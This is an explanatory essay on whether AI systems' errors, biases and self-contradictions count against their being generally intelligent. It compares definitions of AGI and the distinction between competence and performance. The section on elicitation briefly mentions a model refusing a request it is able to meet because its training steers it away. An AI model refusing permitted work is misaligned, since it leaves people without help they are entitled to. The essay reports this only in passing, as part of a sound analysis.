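# Whether a system's mistakes, biases and contradictions show that it is not a general intelligence

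## What the dispute is about

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to do well across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is general intelligence in a machine. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform. For decades AGI was a distant goal, but since 2023 some researchers have claimed that large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have already reached it. Critics often answer by pointing to something one of these systems got wrong.

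Their answer usually has this form:

1. The system produced this output.
2. Nothing generally intelligent would produce it.
3. So the system is not generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, and anyone with a full transcript can usually check the first. The problem is with the second premise, mostly with the word "would".

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the dispute. A lawyer asks for precedents, and the system cites a case that does not exist. A manager asks for references for two engineers with identical records, and the system praises the man's designs and the woman's warmth. A pupil asks whether 91 is prime, and the system says yes, then four lines later writes 91 as 7 times 13. All three outputs are bad, but people who cite them as evidence against a claim of general intelligence can mean quite different things.

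Critics may mean the premise as a definition. "Generally intelligent" then excludes anything that contradicts itself about 91, much as "bachelor" excludes husbands. One such output is a disqualifying failure, however good the system's other work is. But the argument then depends entirely on the definition, so it does not refute an opponent who uses the term differently. Critics also still have to explain why people, who contradict themselves fairly often, do not fail by the same definition.

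Critics probably more often mean the premise as a claim about evidence. A generally intelligent system would be unlikely to invent a court case, so the invention makes general intelligence less likely. This claim is weaker and much easier to defend, but it depends on how often systems with and without general intelligence would invent a case. If the two rates are the same, the invented case is no evidence either way. If a system without general intelligence would do it ten times as often, someone who began at even odds should move to ten to one against the system being generally intelligent. That is a large shift, but further evidence can still reverse it.

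In the case of the references for the two engineers, "Nothing generally intelligent would write that" often means that nothing *ought* to write that. This is a good norm of conduct, but it doesn't show what the system is able to do without a further premise. The critic might add that whatever can recognise unfairness will avoid it, or that judging people fairly is itself in the range of cognitive tasks that general intelligence covers. Some people accept one of these premises with some reason, since a manager who has never noticed that he describes women differently does seem to lack a kind of understanding. Either premise still needs its own argument.

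In practice people shift between the three readings. A critic can pick an output that everyone condemns because it breaks a norm, and treat it as proof that the system is not a general intelligence. It would be proof only if the definition of general intelligence ruled out such outputs. Without such a definition, it is at most moderately strong evidence.

### Ability and conduct

A system's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does it on a given occasion. The same distinction separates competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what the system shows of that ability on one occasion under particular conditions. For example, a pianist with frozen fingers plays badly but hasn't forgotten how to play.

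A bad output shows that a system performed badly, but showing that it lacks competence also requires finding out whether a different prompt, better tools or another attempt would have produced the right answer. Researchers call this elicitation. The transcript about 91 already contains some of this evidence. The system produced the factors itself a few lines later, so inability to factor 91 is a poor explanation of its first answer. It may instead have answered before doing any working, which is a real but different defect.

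Alignment is how well a system's conduct fits what people intend or believe is right. It can vary independently of capability, at least up to a point. Being a criminal doesn't make a forger less skilled, and a pocket calculator does exactly what its owner wants but can do very little. Part of the dispute is about how far this independence goes.

"Bias" can fall on either side of this line, which is why it causes so much confusion. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that the debate had suffered because some people use the word as a neutral description and others as a term of abuse. They use it in an older, neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard, so whether something is biased depends on the standard chosen. An estimate is statistically biased if it departs systematically from, say, the true value in a population, and a judgement is morally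 biased if it departs from a moral norm, such as fairness.

Factual error and unfairness can occur separately. Suppose that nine in ten nurses in some country are women. A system that puts the share at half makes a factual error, even if the error results from something like tact. A system that gets the share right but marks down a male applicant for a nursing job, because he is an unlikely nurse, treats him unfairly. The factual error counts against capability, as any inaccuracy does. Unfair treatment counts against alignment, and bears on capability only with one of the additional premises above.

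### Turing on mistakes

The question of whether an intelligent machine can make mistakes is older than the field of artificial intelligence. On 20 February 1947, the British mathematician Alan Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer then in development (Turing 1947, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*). Towards the end, he addressed the objection that the idea of an intelligent machine is self-contradictory.

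The charge rested on logicians' proof that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into the provable and the unprovable. A machine built to do this must therefore sometimes fail to answer. The argument was that a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and should eventually reach a decision.

Turing answered with a plea for "fair play". A machine could be built to give a wrong answer occasionally instead of sometimes giving none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, he argued, but people tend to disregard those blunders and give them another chance, whereas the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". Defenders of present-day systems like to quote his conclusion that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems, he added, do not establish how much intelligence a machine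 may display if it is not claimed to be infallible.

The theorems concern problems that no method can answer correctly every time, so a machine that always answers them will sometimes be wrong. Whether 91 is prime and whether a court has heard a particular case are not problems of that kind. Turing's argument rules out any definition of intelligence that requires freedom from error, but it does not settle what a mistake on an easy question shows about a system's intelligence.

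A year later, in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing said outright that intelligence does not require freedom from mistakes, and illustrated this with a story about the mathematician Gauss. Told at school to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, the young Gauss at once wrote down 483, presumably using a shortcut that works for any evenly spaced series. Turing imagined two ways the boy might go wrong. A foolish master might have told him to add the numbers one at a time, which would make the shortcut a "mistake" from some points of view, despite its obvious intelligence. Or the master might have set 23 + 34 + 45 and so on up to 199, a series that looks evenly spaced but has 112 where 111 should be. Gauss would use his shortcut and write 1887 instead of the correct 1888, an error that duller children, adding one number at a time, would be less likely to make.

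Turing's story separates two of the readings. When the foolish master faults him, Gauss has broken a norm but shown no lack of ability. With the doctored series he makes a definite error, but he makes it because he has the more powerful method, so someone who knew the cause would, if anything, count the error in his favour. Not every mistake has a cause like that, so the example shows only that one has to ask what caused a mistake before drawing a conclusion from it.

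By 1950 Turing was dealing with the opposite complaint, that a machine was too accurate to be a mind. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduced the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The paper lists things that people said no machine would ever do, including "make mistakes". Critics held that an interrogator could identify the machine by giving it arithmetic problems. Turing's short reply was that a machine programmed for the game would give some wrong answers on purpose.

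Turing's fuller reply was that the critics had confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss an abstract machine, which by definition has none, and in that sense machines never make mistakes. An error of conclusion can arise only once someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output signals. If the signals form a false sentence, the machine has made an error of conclusion, even if it is in perfect working order. It might type nothing but "0 = 1", for example. It might also draw general conclusions from particular observations, and Turing thought we must expect any such method to give wrong results occasionally.

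When a chatbot invents a court case, it is usually making what Turing called an error of conclusion. The chips work and the program runs as written, but the output is false. People often say that the chatbot has "malfunctioned", which is usually wrong in Turing's sense. The distinction doesn't excuse the output, since nobody would call a machine intelligent if it typed "0 = 1" all day, even though it would also be free of faults.

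Turing's 1950 list of things machines supposedly cannot do includes "tell right from wrong" as an item separate from "make mistakes". He defended machines at some length against the charge about mistakes but did not discuss the moral item separately. He also gave no definition of thinking that a bad answer could violate. According to *The Turing Test* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he took doing well in the imitation game to be sufficient but not necessary for thinking, so a machine that does badly may still think.

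### The claim that AGI is already here

In 2023 two computer scientists, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the models of that year were general despite their flaws. They conceded that the models made up scholarly citations and court cases, perpetuated biases from their training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They called the models general because of the range of topics, tasks, kinds of data and languages the models could handle, and above all because the models could take on a new task from a description or a few examples. Earlier systems did only what their engineers had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic one, although later machines far exceed it in speed, memory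 and reliability.

Their main argument about errors is that fixing every flaw, "including those often exhibited by humans", would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project. This decisively answers a critic who demands perfection, but it is much weaker against one who asks for fewer flaws, or for the absence of flaws that people do not have. For example, most lawyers do not invent court cases, so a system that stopped inventing them would not become superintelligent by doing so.

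Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also sort criticisms into prescriptive and empirical ones. A prescriptive critic holds that a system must pass the test and also be built in a certain way. They reject this because a good test should be sufficient on its own. An empirical critic doubts that a certain way of building systems will work, and a system built that way that passes a well-constructed test proves the critic wrong. If tests settle whether a system is general, failures on good tests must count for something too, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that critics who find tests on which models do poorly are doing useful work. They want a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes or no, but they think the line between narrow and general systems is real and that the models of 2023 had crossed it. They also warn against confusing debates about what AGI should be with debates about what it is.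 They are concerned there with who benefits and who is harmed, but the warning applies equally to the biased reference letter.

By February 2026 the claim had reached *Nature*. In the commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues from data science, linguistics and philosophy answer yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). One of the three is David Danks, who also worked on the paper on bias. According to Erika Johnson's write-up for the University of California, they look for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They do not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of thinking or superintelligence, since no individual person has all of these.

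In place of a single test they use three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last:

- the Turing-test level, which takes basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- the expert level, which takes gold-medal results in olympiads, problem-solving at the standard of a doctorate in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
- the superhuman level, which takes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

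They hold that leading language models have met the lower two, and that few humans meet the third. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them as granting that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They say we can recognise clear cases without one, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate. They add that we infer other people's understanding from what those people say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that evidence accumulates.

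Johnson's account also includes their answer to the argument from mistakes, which is that human error does not preclude intelligence, so machine error should not either. This answers the definitional reading for the same reason Turing's reply did. It is less clear whether it also answers the evidential reading. The tiers record achievements, and even a long list of achievements does not tell us how to count the failures that came with them. Human error is relevant, but we would want to know how often people and machines err, on what, and whether their errors have similar causes. *Turing cycles*, a blog post written in reply, objects to the question itself on the grounds that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

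Other opponents say no. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), hold that success on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, is not general intelligence, and that the original idea of AGI includes reliability and resistance to systematic failure. Vannacci, in *AI and the human mind* (2026), and the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment at Daily Nous, object to inferring a system's intelligence from its outputs, the way we infer it in people. Vannacci argues that the known mechanism of a language model already explains what it does, and Maudlin argues that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. Their objection would stand even if the systems never made another mistake, so the invented court case matters mainly to the first group.

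## Choosing a definition, and what it makes of errors

If a system cites a court case it invented, how much the error matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. Under some definitions the error lowers the system's score slightly, under others it is irrelevant, and under a strict enough one it would disqualify the system. People who disagree about a transcript are often using different definitions without noticing, so settling the definition first saves time.

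### Reward in every possible environment

The most general definition is also the most mathematical. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment is whatever responds, such as a game or a conversation, and with each response it sends the agent a number, the reward, that indicates how well things are going. The formula is

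$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, whatever has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
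- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every additional bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count most because Legg and Hutter rely on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Anyone who marks 58 as wrong is assuming that simpler rules are better.

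Under this definition, a wrong answer matters only through its effect on reward, and some errors lead to more reward later. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that spends 80 turns trying things out, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns, the explorer has a total of 36 against the other agent's 90. After 1,000 turns, it leads by 936 to 900, so someone who judged it by its early failures would have chosen the agent that earns less in the long run.

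Legg and Hutter also imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots him. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. They conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the action most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if it then fails.

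Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A law office would take a far longer program to describe than chess, so its weight would be even smaller. A system that routinely fabricated legal cases there would therefore lose almost nothing from its score if it did well in simple environments.

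Human norms can affect the result only through the reward. If an environment gives less reward for an unfair reference letter, an agent that writes one scores lower there. But the sum also includes environments that give more reward for unfair letters, and reversing that preference adds very little to the length of a program. So the formula measures whether an agent can find out what conduct is rewarded, regardless of whether that conduct follows human norms.

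Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build. The ranking of agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length, and Legg and Hutter knew of no elegant way to choose one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights would need some other justification.

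### A weighted sum and a minimum standard

A small example shows how much depends on the way of combining scores. Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so that they weigh 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. System A scores 0.9 in the two simplest and 0 in the third, which, say, requires it to cite real court cases. System B scores 0.7 in all three. The weighted sums are:

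- A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.675
- B: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.7 = 0.6125

A has the higher overall score, although it fails completely in one environment. If a system had to score at least 0.5 in every environment, only B would qualify. A also leads because court cases have a small weight. With equal weights, A would average 0.6 and B would average 0.7.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a general form to both approaches. Write $\Pi(\tau)$ for a system's performance on a task $\tau$, within fixed limits on computing, time and tools. One can take the average of $\Pi(\tau)$ over all tasks, allowing for how often each comes up. Or one can choose a tolerance $\delta$ and look for the largest score $\theta$ that the system reaches on nearly all tasks:

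$$P\big(\Pi(\tau)\ge\theta\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

In the example, dividing the weights by their total gives frequencies of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so A does well on about 86% of tasks. With a tolerance of 0.2, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.7. With a tolerance of 0.1, A scores 0 and B still scores 0.7. Only the share of failures that the examiner will overlook differs between the two cases.

The mix of tasks can matter just as much. With a tolerance of 0.15, A still gets 0.9, but it would get 0 if court cases rose from 14% to 16% of its tasks. Majumdar proves more generally that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, and concludes that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until someone states the tasks, their frequencies, the scoring and the resources allowed.

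### Learning instead of skill

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring performance at all. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, allowing for its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (how much practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (roughly, how far the tasks lie from what it has practised). On this definition, if two systems have similar priors and experience, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. He treats skill as only the output of intelligence, and a system with unlimited practice can become very skilled while hardly generalising.

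On this view, a bad output means little unless we know what practice the system had beforehand. Calling 91 prime is a worse sign in a model trained on thousands of pages about prime numbers than in one that has only just encountered them. For the same reason, a perfect score is weak evidence of intelligence if the model had already seen the questions.

Chen and colleagues, in a passage that a commenter quotes at Daily Nous, reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one. That is true of chess, but it doesn't show that the slow learner would do as well at an unfamiliar game, which is what Chollet wants to know. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, takes a middle position, that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but the everyday notion probably covers more.

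### Paid work, and rank among people

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Under this definition, an error counts against a system if it makes the work worse than a person's. An AI legal assistant that invents one citation in a thousand would pass if human assistants did worse. Since the charter asks only for "most" work, a system could also be very bad at legal work and still qualify through other jobs. The words "highly autonomous" make the standard stricter, because a system that needs a person to check every brief is not very autonomous.

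Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, grades systems by comparing them with people, and separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Performance grades run from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". Scientific American reports that the researchers put ChatGPT and Gemini at "Emerging", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) says that most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to "Competent", which no public system had reached.

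Because the grades are relative to people, an error that most people also make barely lowers a system's grade. But the 2023 paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must do well to count as general rather than narrow, or how to measure the human standard. Until someone settles the list of tasks, critics can include the one a system does worst and defenders can leave it out. In 2026 Google DeepMind added a cognitive taxonomy, a classification of mental abilities, which can guide the choice of tasks but doesn't by itself settle how badly a system may do at any one of them and still count as general.

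### Ten domains and a score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, offer a full list. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They break this down with the help of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each of ten domains carries 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

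| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

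The invented court case is an example of hallucination, a false statement that a system invents and presents as fact. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as a failure of memory retrieval, a domain in which fluency is worth 6% and avoiding hallucination 4%. One of their sample questions asks for the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one. Both models scored 0% for avoiding hallucination. To earn the 4%, a system must answer SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet and hallucinate on fewer than 5% of them.

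The score therefore depends on the rate of hallucination, not on any single case. A system with a rate of 6% loses as many points as one with a rate of 60%, and the most a system can lose is 4 points. But only 100% signifies AGI, so a system that was perfect in every other respect would score 96% and, strictly, not qualify. This may be why Gary Marcus, one of the critics who insist on reliability, could put his name to a definition that gives hallucination so few points.

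Hendrycks and colleagues are themselves wary of the total. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. System A in the example above has the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but keeps only five domains and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system that got full marks in the other four but could not sense or move would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory abilities from an earlier list of sixteen.

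None of the ten domains covers fairness. The definition spreads social understanding over several of them, with empathy under general knowledge and guessing what other people believe under reasoning. A biased reference letter lowers a system's score only if it comes from a gap in one of the ten domains. Ignoring instructions can lower the score slightly, because 1% of it, under memory storage, is for remembering a user's standing preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, and following them unprompted a week later.

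### What each definition makes of a bad output

The table compares these definitions with the Turing test and with the minimum standard from the example.

| Definition | A wrong answer | A norm violation | A contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Counts if the judge thinks a person would not give it | Counts if the judge thinks a person would not do it | Counts if the judge thinks people do not contradict themselves in that way |
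| Universal intelligence | Costs the lost reward, multiplied by the environment's weight | Costs nothing unless the reward depends on the norm | Costs nothing unless it loses reward |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Shows a lack of skill, which is worse the more practice the system has had | Costs nothing unless following the norm is one of the skills | Shows a lack of skill if the task requires consistency |
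| OpenAI's charter | Counts if it makes the work worse than a person's | Counts if clients or employers regard it as bad work | Counts if it spoils the work |
| Levels of AGI | Lowers the system's standing on that task | Costs nothing unless the task list covers such conduct | Lowers its standing if the task requires consistency |
| Ten-domain score | Costs points if it helps push the system below the standard for an item; inventing facts costs at most 4 | Unfairness costs nothing; forgetting a user's preferences costs at most 1 | Has no item of its own, but may cost points in reasoning |
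| Minimum standard on every task | Disqualifies if it brings the score on a task below the minimum | Disqualifies only if good conduct is one of the tasks or part of the scoring | Disqualifies if it brings the score on a task below the minimum |

None of the definitions in the table excludes a system from general intelligence because of one bad output, so a critic who treats one as disqualifying needs a stricter definition. The Turing test comes closest, since one odd sentence can reveal that the speaker is a machine, but Turing did not believe a machine had to pass the test in order to think.

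The middle column depends on where each definition can include human norms. Universal intelligence can include them only through the reward. Chollet's definition, the Levels and the ten-domain score would include them through the list of tasks. Anyone who added "write fair references" to that list would count unfairness as a lack of ability, but would also be assuming that judging people fairly is a cognitive task.

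The charter and the Turing test depend on judges, who apply unwritten norms. Whether an employer objects to a system that writes biased references or keeps using it depends on whether the employer cares about fairness. Judges can also penalise ability. Legg and Hutter recall a Turing test that a human contestant failed because, according to one judge, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

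Under Majumdar's framework, an examiner can also keep conduct out of the score. A separate indicator is 1 when a system breaks a rule on a task and 0 otherwise, and the examiner reports performance together with a limit on how often violations occur. The examiner can instead subtract violations from the score, but reporting them separately seems better because readers can't tell from a single lower number whether the system was less able or behaved worse.

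### The objection that no definition is principled

All these definitions contain choices that could have been different: the reference machine, 10% for each domain, the 5% limit on hallucination, the word "most". Aguilera Briones argues that the more basic problem is that rival definitions measure different things, so the same system can qualify as a general intelligence under one definition but not another.

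Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Psychometric definitions like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, skill-acquisition definitions like Chollet's, and definitions based on a classification of capabilities did not. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing workers, and a sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts altogether. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone and asks for independent checks, so the individual scores deserve less trust than the general finding that the verdict varies with the definition.

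One explanation for the dispute comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described "essentially contested concepts" as terms from politics, art and morality that competent speakers keep disputing because the words both describe and praise. If "intelligent" is such a word, more test results won't end the argument. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people.

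Whoever sets the definition decides when people can say that AGI has arrived, which, as Aguilera Briones points out, affects company valuations and regulation. Outsiders therefore have reason to check a definition whose author profits from it, though the profit doesn't make it false. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as any AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. Under such a definition, errors such as invented court cases would count against a system only if they drove away enough customers to keep its profit below the threshold.

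Chen and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that we can recognise clear cases without an exact threshold. This works for pocket calculators, or a machine that only typed "0 = 1", because they fail every definition in the table. It works less well for the systems in dispute, which meet some definitions and fail others. For those, the best answer is probably Majumdar's, which is to state the tasks and the scoring before giving a verdict. A 5% limit may be arbitrary, but whether a system meets it is a matter of fact. A critic can then say that a system is not generally intelligent in a stated sense, which is a smaller claim than most critics want to make but one that evidence can settle.

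### The charge of moving goalposts

Defenders of AI systems complain that critics set a harder standard whenever a machine meets the old one. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the term AGI has acted as "a constantly moving goalpost", with criteria that shift as machines master tasks once thought to require human intellect, from mathematics to art. They wrote a numerical definition partly to stop this.

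But standards have also become easier. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

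Defenders sometimes change their standard as well. Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues begin with a human standard: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Yet when critics object that some of those tasks involve moving about in the world, Chen and colleagues call the demand anthropocentric.

Some changes of standard are legitimate, and Legg and Hutter provide a way to identify them by separating a definition from the tests for it. They use randomness as a comparison. A random sequence has no significant regularity, but nobody can check for every possible regularity, so people run a limited number of statistical tests. Someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed all of these tests, and if passing them were the definition of randomness, that sequence would count as random. The right response is to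 look for better tests and keep the definition.

The same reasoning justifies replacing an exam that a model could pass by repeating its training data, which is Mitchell's complaint about giving machines the SAT and the bar exam. But adding a new requirement, such as never being rude, changes the definition, and a critic who does this should say so, even if the new definition is better.

Whether critics move the goalposts when they bring up invented court cases depends on what they required before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that reliability was part of the original idea of AGI, and if they are right, their standard has not moved. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued from the range of tasks a model can take on and never required reliability. Hendrycks and colleagues published their limit of 5% when both models they scored were failing it, so if a later system passes, anyone can check whether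 they keep to it.

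## Finding out whether the system could have done better

Suppose a critic and a defender have agreed on a definition, and the system then fails at something the definition covers. Before either of them draws a conclusion, they need to know which of three things happened:

- The system could not do the task, however anyone put the question.
- It could have done the task but did not, because the wording threw it off, it had no room for working, or chance went against it.
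- It would not do the task, because its training steers it away from the answer, as when a model refuses a request that it is able to meet.

A system's inability to do a task counts directly against the claim that it is a general intelligence. An occasional failure at a task it can do counts for less, though it still matters under a definition that limits the rate of errors. A refusal is weak evidence about ability and mostly raises questions about conduct. Elicitation is the main way to tell whether a system that failed at a task is able to do it.

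### From Chomsky to fair comparisons

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance central to his field in 1965. Competence, as Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*, is a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar. Performance is the use of that knowledge, which is affected by limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue. For example, English grammar permits "The key that the man that the dog bit dropped is lost". Most people lose track of this sentence when they hear it, but they can work out who dropped what if they have a pencil and a minute. A Chomskyan concludes that they know the grammatical rule but didn't have enough memory to apply it as they listened.

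According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the distinction. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs only because she doesn't understand the question, and a model may fail because of the format of the prompt or of the required answer.

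Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback and the models had not, so the comparison measured preparation as well as grammar. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting than the people had faced.

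### How a competent system can fail

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe Lampinen's result as part of a broader argument that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Psychologists use it to question both people's successes and their failures, since a student who cheats can pass without knowing the subject and a nervous student can fail despite knowing it. With language models, researchers almost always use it to discount successes and hardly ever to discount failures. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the motive is a reasonable wish not to see human qualities where there are none, but they think the asymmetry is itself a bias unless someone can justify it.

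They define competence without reference to human knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of causes that can make a competent system fail.

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat average people at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool that runs code, such as a Python interpreter. People have to count too, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet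 as they do.

Another reason language models have trouble counting the letters in a word is that they don't receive letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and gives the model a number for each. "Strawberry" may arrive as two or three tokens, and their numbers don't show the three r's. Whether this excuses a wrong count depends on what is being claimed about the system. Counting letters is a side issue if the claim is about reasoning by analogy. But if the claim is that the system can do whatever a literate adult can do with a word, that includes counting its letters, so a wrong count is evidence against the claim even though tokens explain the error.

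Too little computation can also hide an ability. A Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results showing that it cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer at once. Writing out the steps first, known as a chain of thought, lets it do more computation. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) improved a model's results on hard mathematics and science questions by letting it write more before it answered.

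Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat an internal step many times without writing anything. In one test, it had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and needed larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few repetitions its answer was "jars", and after more it was "glow sticks", which is correct. The question and the model were the same, so the early answer is poor evidence that the model could not solve the problem. The system that called 91 prime and then factored it may also have answered before doing enough computation.

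Millière and Rathkopf call the remaining cause mechanistic interference, in which a network has learned a method that works but another process disrupts it. Their main example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied a Transformer as it learned this. The network memorised answers from its training data and also formed a general method, but the memorised answers kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed them.

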